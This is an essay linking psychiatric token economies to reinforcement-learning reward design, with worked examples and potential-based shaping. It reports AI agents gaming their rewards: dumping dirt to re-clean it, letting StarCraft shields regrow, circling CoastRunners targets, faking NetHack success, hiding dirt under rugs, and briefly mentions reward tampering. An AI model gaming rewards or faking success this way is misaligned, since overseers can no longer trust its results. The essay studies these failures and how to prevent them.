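# What institutional token economies reveal about rewarding state changes in reinforcement learning

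## Token economies and reward functions: the background

A token economy is a programme in a hospital, prison, school or similar institution in which people earn tokens for listed conduct and exchange them for goods or privileges. Psychologists built the modern version in the early 1960s for patients who had spent years on psychiatric wards. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

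In both token economies and reinforcement learning, someone must specify in advance what earns a reward, and the learner then adapts to the rule as written. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether to reward things being right or the act of putting them right. The choice matters because a ward that gives patients tokens for cleaning up messes may also give them a reason to make messes, and a trained program could in principle learn to exploit a similar rule in the same way.

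### How a token economy runs

The staff begin by listing target behaviors. In *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975), Ayllon wrote that the list has to describe performance an observer can see and count, so a child's "school phobia" becomes a low rate of attendance. A kind of contract then sets out which behaviors bring rewards and which bring penalties. Each rule is a contingency, which states what a person must do, or what must be true, for a token to change hands.

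Tokens may be poker chips, stickers, or points on a card. Their only value is in the goods and privileges they buy, which behaviour analysts call back-up reinforcers. In *The Token Economy*, Doll, McLaughlin and Barretto (2013) describe an experiment in which every participant worked faster for tokens that bought a variety of things than for tokens that bought a single favourite. They also advise teachers to pick tokens that pupils cannot easily copy.

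Many programmes also fine patients tokens for doing something on a list of unwanted conduct, a practice called response cost. Ayllon thought it especially practical in large institutions, because the token system already supplies the currency.

The model for later programmes was a ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, where Ayllon worked with the psychologist Nathan Azrin. Prosser (1974), in *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program with Chronic Psychiatric Patients*, describes about 45 patients, all women, with a median age of about 50 and a median hospital stay of about 16 years. They had become apathetic and dependent. Ayllon and Azrin gave them tokens for looking after themselves and for doing jobs around the institution.

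Ayllon and Azrin watched what these patients did when left alone to find out what they would work for. They relied on the Premack principle, which holds that an activity people often choose can serve as a reward for one they seldom choose. Wexler (1974), in *Of Rights and Reinforcers*, recounts the results from Ayllon and Azrin's 1968 book. Some patients hid their belongings under their mattresses, so the staff sold the key to a locked cabinet for tokens. Others hid in corners of the ward, so tokens bought a portable screen or a bedroom with a door. The list also included supervised walks, religious services, a personal chair, television and appointments with the psychologist, and patients could get the items on it only with tokens.

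Prices varied by institution and often by the patient's standing in it. A technician quoted by Wexler, a law professor, said that a newcomer at Patton State Hospital in California paid one token to go to bed and one for a meal. Wexler objected that a privilege works as a reward only if the institution first withholds it. In 1972 a federal court in Alabama had held that committed patients have a right to many of the things token economies sold, including a comfortable bed, a locker and adequate meals.

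Someone also has to check whether a token has been earned. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, reported that objective, standardised criteria allowed ordinary ward attendants to run the programme. This made token economies cheap, but it also meant that payment depended on what an attendant could see when checking. An attendant who finds a clean floor may not know how it got dirty an hour before.

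Ayllon and Azrin tested the token economy on their ward in six experiments, summarised by Prosser, mostly by removing and then restoring the link between work and payment. When patients received their tokens before the day's work, they stopped turning up for it. When the experimenters removed the tokens and made the privileges free, work fell considerably, though ten of 36 patients continued at a reduced level. Patients choosing between jobs chose according to pay, even when that meant taking jobs they had not liked.

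This is good evidence that most of the patients attended to the terms of payment, but it has weaknesses. Each phase of the experiments came with new instructions, so some of the sudden changes may have come from the instructions rather than the tokens. Tokens hardly affected self-care. By Wexler's account, eight of 44 patients did not respond at all, and Ayllon and Azrin suspected that nothing on sale interested them. Whether patients attended to the terms matters as much for gaming as for treatment, because only someone who adjusts to the terms of payment can exploit them.

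### The spread of token programmes

By December 1969, US Veterans Administration hospitals had 27 token economies with 937 patients, according to a review by the psychologists Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin that Prosser quotes. *The Token Economy* (Liberman, 2000) counts 110 programmes for psychiatric patients across the United States and Western Europe during the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978, a commission of the American Psychological Association wrote of "thousands" of undocumented programmes.

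By then the method had spread beyond psychiatric wards. Schools used it for discipline and academic work, and prisons and homes for delinquent boys used it too. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Kazdin (1980) described it as widely used in treatment, rehabilitation and education. By the time Kazdin reviewed the field again in 1982, research had passed its peak, which Doll and colleagues place in the 1970s. Hospital programmes dwindled as long-stay patients moved into the community. Liberman also blames cost, the difficulty of keeping staff consistent, and resistance from professionals trained in other schools of therapy.

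Token economies are still widely used outside hospitals. Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, call them "near-universal" in the services that behaviour analysts provide, and they remain a standard tool in classrooms. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners in an Italian Prison* describes a version in which inmates earned a sticker for each day without property destruction, aggression or self-injury. But of 96 token-economy studies in a systematic review cited in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, only 18 described all the main parts of their procedure fully enough for someone else to repeat it, so it is often unclear exactly what a programme rewarded.

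### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

A robot that cleans a hospital floor illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state, written s, is the situation at a given moment, such as a dirty floor and a half-full battery. The robot takes an action, a, such as mopping, waiting or recharging, and the world moves to a new state, s′. The step from s to s′ is called a transition. Mopping does not always work, so transitions have probabilities, and p(s′|s,a) is the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

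The learner goes by the name of agent. Its policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The standard of a good policy is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so there is a mild pressure to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step.

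The return also satisfies G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, so the return at each step is that step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and never gives up reward now for more later. With γ close to 1, a policy can include steps that earn nothing or lose reward, if they lead to enough reward later. Most useful behaviour requires such steps, since a robot has to cross the corridor before it can mop the far end. An agent that dirtied a floor to collect the reward for cleaning it would also be taking an unrewarded step for the sake of later reward.

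### Three forms of reward function

The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happened. Designers write it in three ways, which differ in what the number can depend on.

The simplest reward function, R(s), depends only on the state. A parent who gives a child a coin whenever the bedroom is tidy at bedtime is using this kind of rule. The child gets the coin no matter who tidied the room or whether it was ever untidy.

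With R(s,a), the reward depends on the state and on what the agent does in it. For example, a taxi driver earns a certain amount for driving a mile, and more for driving the same mile at night.

A reward function of the form R(s,a,s′) can depend on the state before the action, the action itself, and the state after it. A plumber who charges only if a broken boiler works again afterwards is paid this way. So is the winner of a bet on losing five kilograms between two weighings, since settling the bet requires both weights.

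The forms nest. A rule that needs only the state is a special case of a rule that may look at state and action, and both are special cases of R(s,a,s′). Murphy also gives the formula for going the other way, by averaging over the states that might come next:

R(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) R(s,a,s′), summed over all s′.

Suppose a robot earns 1 whenever the floor goes from dirty to clean, and mopping a dirty floor works nine times in ten. The expected reward for mopping is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 if the floor is dirty, and 0 if it is already clean. In this form, a reward for change looks exactly like a reward for mopping dirty floors. Even R(s) can express it if the designer includes yesterday's condition of the floor in today's state. We can therefore learn very little about incentives from the designer's notation. It is more useful to ask whether a bad state must occur before anyone can earn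 the reward.

A language model's reward has to come from a judgement of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers and tends to give higher scores to the kind people prefer. Training then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can do the scoring. It compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The state here is the request plus the text so far, and each action adds another piece of text. Engineers call these pieces tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens in a token economy. In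 their basic versions, both methods score the finished answer without comparing it to an earlier draft.

### Acts, changes and states on a ward

A ward can write its rules in the same three ways. Imagine that a hospital wants a floor kept clean and a patient can earn one token a day for it. The staff could reward an act (mopping), a change (the floor going from dirty to clean), or a state (the floor being clean at eight o'clock). Suppose ordinary traffic dirties the floor two days a week, and the patient always has it clean again by eight.

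| What earns the token | What the attendant must see | Tokens in a week with two dirty days | Tokens in a week with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor, once a day | The patient mopping | 7, if the patient mops daily | 7, if the patient mops daily |
| Turning a dirty floor into a clean one | The floor before and after | 2 | 0 |
| The floor being clean at eight o'clock | The floor at eight | 7 | 7 |

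Paying for mopping rewards effort, though some of that effort goes into floors that don't need it. Paying for a clean floor at eight o'clock gets the hospital what it wants, but it also pays a patient who has done nothing all week because the floor happened to stay clean, and a psychologist trying to rouse apathetic patients may see little point in that. Paying for the change from dirty to clean rewards work that was both needed and successful, which makes it an understandable choice. But it is the only one of the three rules under which a patient cannot earn a token in a week when the floor stays clean.

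Mopping is in one respect a misleading example of paying for an act, because a person can mop a clean floor. Many other acts are possible only when something is already wrong, such as wiping up a spill, changing wet sheets or apologising for a quarrel. A rule that pays for wiping up spills names an act, so as written it belongs with R(s,a), but the patient can earn from it only when there is a spill. For the patient's income, it therefore works like a payment for change. By contrast, the Italian prison's rule gave an inmate a sticker for getting through the day without an incident, so an incident could only lose the inmate the sticker.

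A patient who relies on tokens earned by fixing problems therefore needs problems to fix. Accidents and other people will cause some of them. The patient could also cause a problem, or let one arise that a moment's care would have prevented, and then collect the token for fixing it. Whether this is worth doing must depend on the size of the payment, the effort and the chance of getting caught, and a patient may never think of it. Does paying patients for changes predictably lead them to create problems?

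## When causing a problem pays

The standard example of a reward that encourages an agent to cause problems so it can fix them is a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) say one plausible measure of the robot's performance is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that some clever robot will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

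In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot can now get the highest score without new dirt from outside, by "cleaning up the dirt, then dumping it all on the floor" and starting again. The textbook instead suggests awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise.

Later writers have borrowed the idea. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust as an example of reward hacking, the usual term for scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office robot that creates messes because it earns reward for cleaning them up. The same robot appears in *Social Impact*, a section of another textbook. These are all thought experiments, so they cannot show whether any robot or patient has ever done this, but we can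 check the argument they contain.

The dirt that the robot dumps is a manufactured problem, one that someone causes or deliberately allows to arise in order to collect the reward for removing it. A vacuum cleaner has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so for a machine "in order to" can only mean that the same training without a reward for removal would not have produced the behaviour.

### A room that is clean or dirty

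Suppose a room is either clean or dirty, and a robot acts on it once per step. Cleaning a dirty room earns a reward of 1, minus 0.2 for effort, for a net reward of 0.8. Dirtying a clean room gives a reward of −0.1. The discount factor is 0.9, and a clean room stays clean if the robot leaves it alone.

Starting from a clean room, the robot can dirty it now and clean it on the next step. That cycle is worth

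−0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.62.

Two steps later the room is clean again and the robot can repeat the cycle, with all rewards multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81. The value V of cycling forever therefore satisfies V = 0.62 + 0.81V, which gives V = 0.62 / 0.19, or about 3.26. Leaving the room clean is worth 0, so the robot does best by repeating the cycle, which keeps the room dirty half the time.

Suppose the designer instead pays 1 for every step that ends with the room clean. Leaving the room alone is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cycling is still worth 3.26, because only the cleaning step ends with a clean room and the costs are the same as before. Even if dirtying the room cost nothing, cycling would be worth less than leaving it alone, because the robot would lose a payment each time it dirtied the room.

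### What the argument needs

The robot's profit under the original rule depends on five premises:

1. Someone pays for removing the problem.
2. The agent can cause the problem or let it arise.
3. Causing it costs the agent less than the payment brings in.
4. The agent can collect the payment again and again.
5. Nobody traces the problem to the agent, or the fine for causing it is too small to matter.

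The robot gains nothing from dirt if removing it is not itself rewarded. A designer can instead reward each step that ends with the room clean, or reward mopping, as long as the robot can mop a clean floor. Another remedy, which has its own mathematical theory, is to keep the reward for cleaning and subtract the same amount whenever the room gets dirty.

Some agents cannot cause the problem they are rewarded for fixing. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a world of two squares, in which the robot can only move left, move right or suck up dirt, and clean squares stay clean. Rewarding the robot for collecting dirt would be harmless there, because it could collect each patch only once and never put it back. The same reward would become risky if an engineer added a way to empty the bag onto the floor. Nobody can therefore tell from a reward function alone whether an agent can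 gain by causing problems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, draws the same lesson about reward hacking in general.

Designers can easily overlook how an agent might restore the conditions for reward, as one of their accounts shows. Researchers were training teams of agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that the agents learned not to finish off such a unit when they had the chance. Instead, they repeatedly let its shield recover and damaged it again. The agents could not repair the shield themselves, but waiting for it to recover was enough to earn more reward. These trained agents behaved much like the vacuum cleaner in the textbook, though Samvelyan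 gives no figures for how often they did this or how much extra reward it brought.

Dirtying the room in order to clean it would be a net loss for the robot if dirtying reduced its reward by more than 0.72, the discounted value of the later cleaning. The designer could also make the cycle unprofitable by lowering the payment. With a payment of 0.3, cleaning a room that is already dirty still earns a net 0.1, but dirtying the room first yields −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01. Any payment between 0.2 and about 0.31 rewards the robot enough to clean existing dirt but not enough to create more. This range is narrow when causing damage reduces the robot's reward only slightly, and it disappears when causing damage doesn't reduce it at all.

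Causing a problem and fixing it also takes time that the agent could spend on other work. A robot that could earn 0.33 a step on another job would do slightly better there, since two steps of that job are worth 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.627. Patients therefore have less reason to make messes on a ward with plenty of other paid work than on one where cleaning is the only source of tokens.

Rewarding the robot only once reduces the harm but may not remove the incentive, because one cycle from a clean room is still worth 0.62. A limit works better when real problems are common. If a patient can earn one token a day for making an unmade bed, and the bed is unmade every morning after sleep, the patient gains nothing by messing it up again at noon. Amodei and colleagues list a cap on reward among their possible remedies for reward hacking, but warn that it would not stop a robot from closing its eyes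 to avoid seeing dirt.

Without a limit, small repeated rewards can add up to more than a large one-time reward. In the example, a single bonus of 3 for finishing the job and leaving would not be enough, because cycling is worth 3.26. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a real case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to fetch a key. Finishing the level ended the game and all further reward, but a learned reward function also gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. According to Dharna and colleagues, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon to hit three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Both cases show how strongly a repeatable reward can lead an agent to neglect the job, although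 neither agent created a problem to earn it. The ladder was always there, and the targets came back by themselves.

### Adding a fine

In its vacuum cleaner example, *Agents* (2022), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, suggests a large penalty for dumping dirt and a small one for moving. Dumping can be penalized only when someone notices it, so the penalty must be larger if dumping often goes unnoticed.

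Let b be the payment for removing the problem, r the agent's cost of repairing it and d the agent's cost of causing it. Let p be the chance that someone detects the agent causing it, and f the fine. Causing the problem is profitable when

γ(b − r) > d + pf.

The left side is the agent's gain from the repair, discounted because the repair comes one step after the damage. The right side consists of the effort of causing the damage and the average fine. In the clean-room example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

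With a one-in-four chance of detection, a fine of 1, equal to the payment, brings the right side to 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. That is less than 0.72, so the robot still profits. A fine of 3 brings it to 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85, so the robot does better to leave the room clean. The break-even fine is 2.48. The table gives the value of one cycle for other combinations.

| Chance of detection | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 3 |
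|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.88 |

On a ward with the same costs, a fine that only takes back the token deters the patient only if staff catch them more than 62 per cent of the time. Attendants who check the floor only after it has been cleaned will rarely catch patients that often.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that the fine is immediate and that a robot that is fined can still clean the room and collect the reward. It also treats a one-in-four chance of losing 3 as equal to a certain loss of 0.75, whereas a nervous patient might weigh the risk more heavily. The incentive weakens only slowly as the wait before the repair grows. With no fine, the robot in the example would still profit if it had to wait 19 steps between dirtying the room and cleaning it.

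The formula also assumes that a clean room stays clean. If rooms often get dirty by themselves, the robot can save effort by waiting instead of dirtying them. In the example, without fines, waiting earns the robot more than dirtying the room only when the chance of the room getting dirty by itself on the next step exceeds about 77 per cent.

Excluding a cheat from the scheme is a much weaker threat when the cheat has little honest income to lose. If the room never gets dirty by itself, a robot caught cheating and dismissed loses no honest income. Even if dismissal comes before the robot can collect for the cleaning, cheating is still profitable unless the chance of detection is above 86 per cent.

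### Similar conduct with other causes

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as any behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Creating problems in order to be rewarded for fixing them is a small part of this class. Much of the rest is superficially similar but needs different remedies.

A patient who steals tokens from an attendant's drawer gets them without causing or fixing a problem, so a lock will do more good than a better rule for awarding tokens. The machine equivalent is reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of an AI system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

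A patient may falsely report wiping up a spill that never existed, or may push real dirt under a rug and claim the floor is clean. Paying for a clean floor removes the reason to make dirt but not the reason to hide it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation. A robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted covered squares as clean. After 500 rounds of training on the sensor's readings, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, along with demonstrations of honest cleaning. That robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

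The robot in this experiment could not make a clean square dirty, so no reward could have led it to create a problem. It also learned on one fixed layout. Osei's result is good evidence that rewarding apparent cleanliness can fail, but the experiment did not test how often robots would dump dirt if they could.

Dharna and colleagues also collected an account of a false report from the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers wanted an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent instead stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success accepted it, so the agent appeared to succeed 40 per cent of the time.

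Neglect leaves a problem in place because nobody has enough reason to deal with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone (1) than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), although the owner would prefer the latter (2 against 1). The paper calls such a pair of reward functions hackable because they rank two options in opposite orders. The robot has no reason to make the kitchen dirtier, since it gains nothing from the dirt. The owner can fix the neglect by rewarding the robot for the kitchen too, but if the reward is for removing dirt, the robot may learn to make the kitchen dirty so that it can clean it again.

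Withholding good conduct until someone pays for it is harder to distinguish from manufacturing a problem. Suppose a patient who used to straighten the day room chairs for nothing stops when tokens are introduced, and the chairs stay crooked until the staff add them to the list of paid jobs. The disorder is real, and the patient let it arise on purpose, but did so to get a new rule, whereas someone who manufactures problems collects under an existing one. Once payment begins, a patient who was holding out will straighten the chairs, leaving fewer crooked, while a patient who is manufacturing work will make more of them crooked.

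Finally, a person can worsen the starting measurement to make a later gain look larger. Someone who has bet on losing five kilograms can wear heavy boots to the first weighing, and a pupil who earns tokens for improvement can fail the September test on purpose. The boots don't change the person's real weight, and the pupil has not forgotten anything. If the bettor overate for the month before the first weighing, the extra weight would be real and, by the definition, a manufactured problem. A second, independent weighing would detect the boots but not the overeating.

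### Firefighters, unmade beds and delayed treatment

In a well-documented case, Italian police announced in August 2017 that they were investigating 15 volunteer firefighters from Santa Croce Camerina in Sicily on suspicion of arson. According to the Polizia di Stato's *Operazione "Efesto"*, the volunteers received an allowance only for going out on calls, not for waiting at the station. *Italian firefighters arrested on suspicion of arson* (Beswick, 2017) gives the rate as 10 euros an hour. All 15 worked the same shift, which went out 120 times while another crew went out 40 times.

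Some of the men in the crew created real problems by setting fire to rubbish bins and land, usually with fireworks. They also made false reports to the emergency line, or asked relatives and friends to make them. Stray animals were convenient to report because an animal can wander off before anyone arrives and nobody needs to account for the water. The police did not say how many of the 120 call-outs were for fires the men had set and how many were false reports, so we cannot treat the difference of 80 as a count of fires.

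All five premises held for this crew. Lighting a bin took little effort, there were plenty of bins and dry land to burn, and a bigger fire took longer to put out and so paid more. The scheme ran from 2013 to 2015. Then the fire service noticed irregularities in the crew's records, and the police put GPS trackers on the vehicles. According to the Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, the tracker placed the crew leader's car where the fires started, minutes before the calls came in. The police say nearly all the men admitted their part under questioning, so the main facts are fairly secure even without the result of a trial. Other volunteers had noticed the crew's extra income, and some wanted to move to the busy shift.

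The case shows that people will do this for modest sums of money. We can learn only from ward records whether psychiatric patients did it for tokens. Not every firefighter who sets fires fits the definition, because some do it for the excitement and would do it without the allowance. A firefighter who sets a fire to win praise for putting it out does fit if praise counts as payment. I see no good reason to exclude it, since token economies also relied on rewards other than money.

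A patient who lets a bed get untidy is harder to judge. Sleeping in a bed makes it untidy, and that isn't manufacturing a problem. Pulling the sheets off at noon to make the bed again for a token clearly is. An intermediate case is a patient who notices a crooked blanket, would normally straighten it in passing, and leaves it for the attendant's next round because making an untidy bed can earn a token but having a made one earns nothing.

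One way to settle such cases is to ask what would have happened if the patient had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues consider a similar test for a robot's side effects, which compares the results of its actions with those of a robot that stands still. They point out that standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The test gives the wrong answer for the bed, because a patient who does nothing also ends up with a crooked blanket. A better comparison is with what the same patient would have done without the token for repair. If the blanket would have been straight, the patient let the problem arise to earn the token, whereas a patient who never cared about blankets was only neglectful.

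An attendant looking at an untidy bed cannot tell whether the patient messed it up to get paid for making it or just neglected it, but an experiment might show which. Staff could use Ayllon and Azrin's method of removing the link between work and payment, and count how often beds became untidy during the day as well as how often patients made them. Deliberate untidying should fall once payment no longer depends on making the bed, while neglect should continue about as before.

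Suppose a clinic pays nurses a bonus for each crisis they resolve, and a nurse leaves an infected wound untreated until it becomes a crisis. The manufactured problem is the deterioration that prompt treatment would have prevented, not the original wound, which the nurse did not cause. If the nurse treats the wound promptly but records it as worse than it was, the patient does not deteriorate, but the report is false. Delay alone does not show that a nurse manufactured a problem, because the nurse may have had sicker patients to see first.

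The cost d in the formula is the cost to the person who causes the problem, not to everyone who suffers from it. Delaying may take the nurse no effort, yet the patient could lose a leg. If the nurse cares about the patient, d is large and the bonus doesn't tempt the nurse. If not, d is close to zero, and the harm to the patient, however large, won't discourage the delay unless someone adds it to the fine.

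## Why an equal charge for damage removes the incentive

A designer can charge for damage by giving every state a score, rewarding the agent when the score rises, and taking back the same amount when it falls, whatever caused the fall. Unlike a fine for making a mess, this rule doesn't depend on catching whoever made it. Researchers worked out the mathematics of such rules in the late 1990s, after some agents had learned to collect reward by going round in circles.

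### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the program earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The program earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal, and kept all of it on the way back because the reward function had no charge for riding away.

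The soccer robot had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reported the case, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells it. The robot earned reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Each new contact earned reward and breaking contact carried no charge, so the robot could collect reward for the same improvement repeatedly. An equal charge for losing contact would have stopped the vibrating, though it might not have taught the robot to play much soccer, since the robot would then do well to stay pressed against the ball.

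In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a boat in the game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The fault was that the targets reappeared and could be hit for points again, so the boat never had to undo anything to keep scoring.

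Rewarding the boat once for each target is simpler than deducting the same amount whenever a target reappears. The deduction would also make circling earn nothing, but it requires treating a reappearing target as damage, which nobody would naturally do.

### Payments that cancel

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent. It helps when the real reward is rare. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle may ride around for hours without earning anything if it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The difficulty is guiding the agent without giving it a new purpose.

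Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move along the row costs 1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. By repeating this and never finishing, the bicycle can eventually earn more than any ride to the goal would.

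Now suppose the designer scores the four positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, gives the goal a 9 as well, and adds the change in score to the reward at every move. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Every ride from the first position to the goal collects the same 9 extra, whatever route the bicycle takes, so the extra reward cannot affect which ride is best.

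Discounting spoils this slightly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a bicycle that moves forward collects 3 at once, and the charge of 3 for moving back on the next step weighs only 2.7. The bicycle has in effect had an interest-free loan, and it comes out 0.3 ahead. To remove this gain, the designer multiplies the score of the new state by γ before subtracting the score of the old one. The extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then

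F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential function, gives every state its score. Rewards of this form are called potential-based shaping. Moving forward now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Moving back costs 3 one step later, which also weighs 2.7, and the two cancel.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, the first three extra rewards, each with its discount, are

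γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line reappears with a minus sign in the next, so the three lines add up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This cancellation is called telescoping, and after T steps it leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the γᵀΦ(s_T) term vanishes if the process goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The agent's total extra reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started.

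With an equal charge for damage, no cycle can earn more than the alternatives in the long run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against claiming that a cycle generates no shaping reward, because single steps around it may well earn some. The total over a whole cycle may also differ from zero.

Suppose a robot can clean or dirty a room, where the clean room scores 1, the dirty room scores 0, and γ is 0.9. Dirtying the room brings −1, and cleaning it on the next step brings 0.9, which is worth 0.81 at the start, for a total of −0.19. A robot that leaves the room clean receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on each step, which also totals −0.19 over two steps after discounting. Both robots end in the same state with the same extra reward, so once effort is counted, the one that made the mess is worse off.

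### Both halves of the theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential-based shaping to any reward function doesn't change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential function Φ, even a badly chosen one, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment works.

The proof uses Q(s,a), the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Potential-based shaping changes Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that fell short of the optimum by 2 before shaping still falls short by 2 afterwards. This is reassuring because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

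By the other half of the theorem, if an extra reward for transitions does not have the potential-based form, some environment exists in which an agent that maximises the combined reward will do worse by the original one. For example, with the bonus of 3 for riding forward, a detour of one move forward and one back loses 2 in original reward but earns 3 in bonuses, so the agent gains by taking it. With a bonus of 1, the detour would not be worthwhile in this row, but it would be in a row where each move lost only 0.2. No one-sided bonus is safe unless the designer knows how much reward each move loses. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards without the potential-based form.

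This half of the theorem concerns what a designer can guarantee without knowing how the environment works. Other rewards can still be harmless in some environments. For example, a reward for collecting dirt is harmless where the robot cannot put the dirt back. Multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number is also safe, because it changes the units but not the ranking of policies. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* points out that the original proof of this half made an assumption about the environment's possible transitions, and that researchers obtained a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022.

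### A payment for change that amounts to a payment for the state

The natural rule on a ward is to give a token when a bed goes from unmade to made and take one away when it goes from made to unmade. This two-sided payment for change is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Staff would not work out the version that corrects for delay, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When γ is below 1, the uncorrected payment is not potential-based, so the 1999 guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same does not cover it, and in general it does change the agent's optimal policy.

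Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the potential-based reward into the plain change in score and a small remainder. Turned round, their identity reads

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The expression in square brackets is potential-based shaping, and its discounted sum over an endless future is −Φ(s₀). Adding up the other part step by step gives the return from the plain two-sided payment:

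(1 − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s₀), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is what an agent would receive if, at every step, the designer gave it (1 − γ) times the score of the state it had reached. The last term is fixed before the agent acts. Rewarding improvements and charging equally for deteriorations therefore differs only by a constant from a state payment, which rewards the agent for how things stand, whoever or whatever brought that about, so an agent that maximises one also maximises the other.

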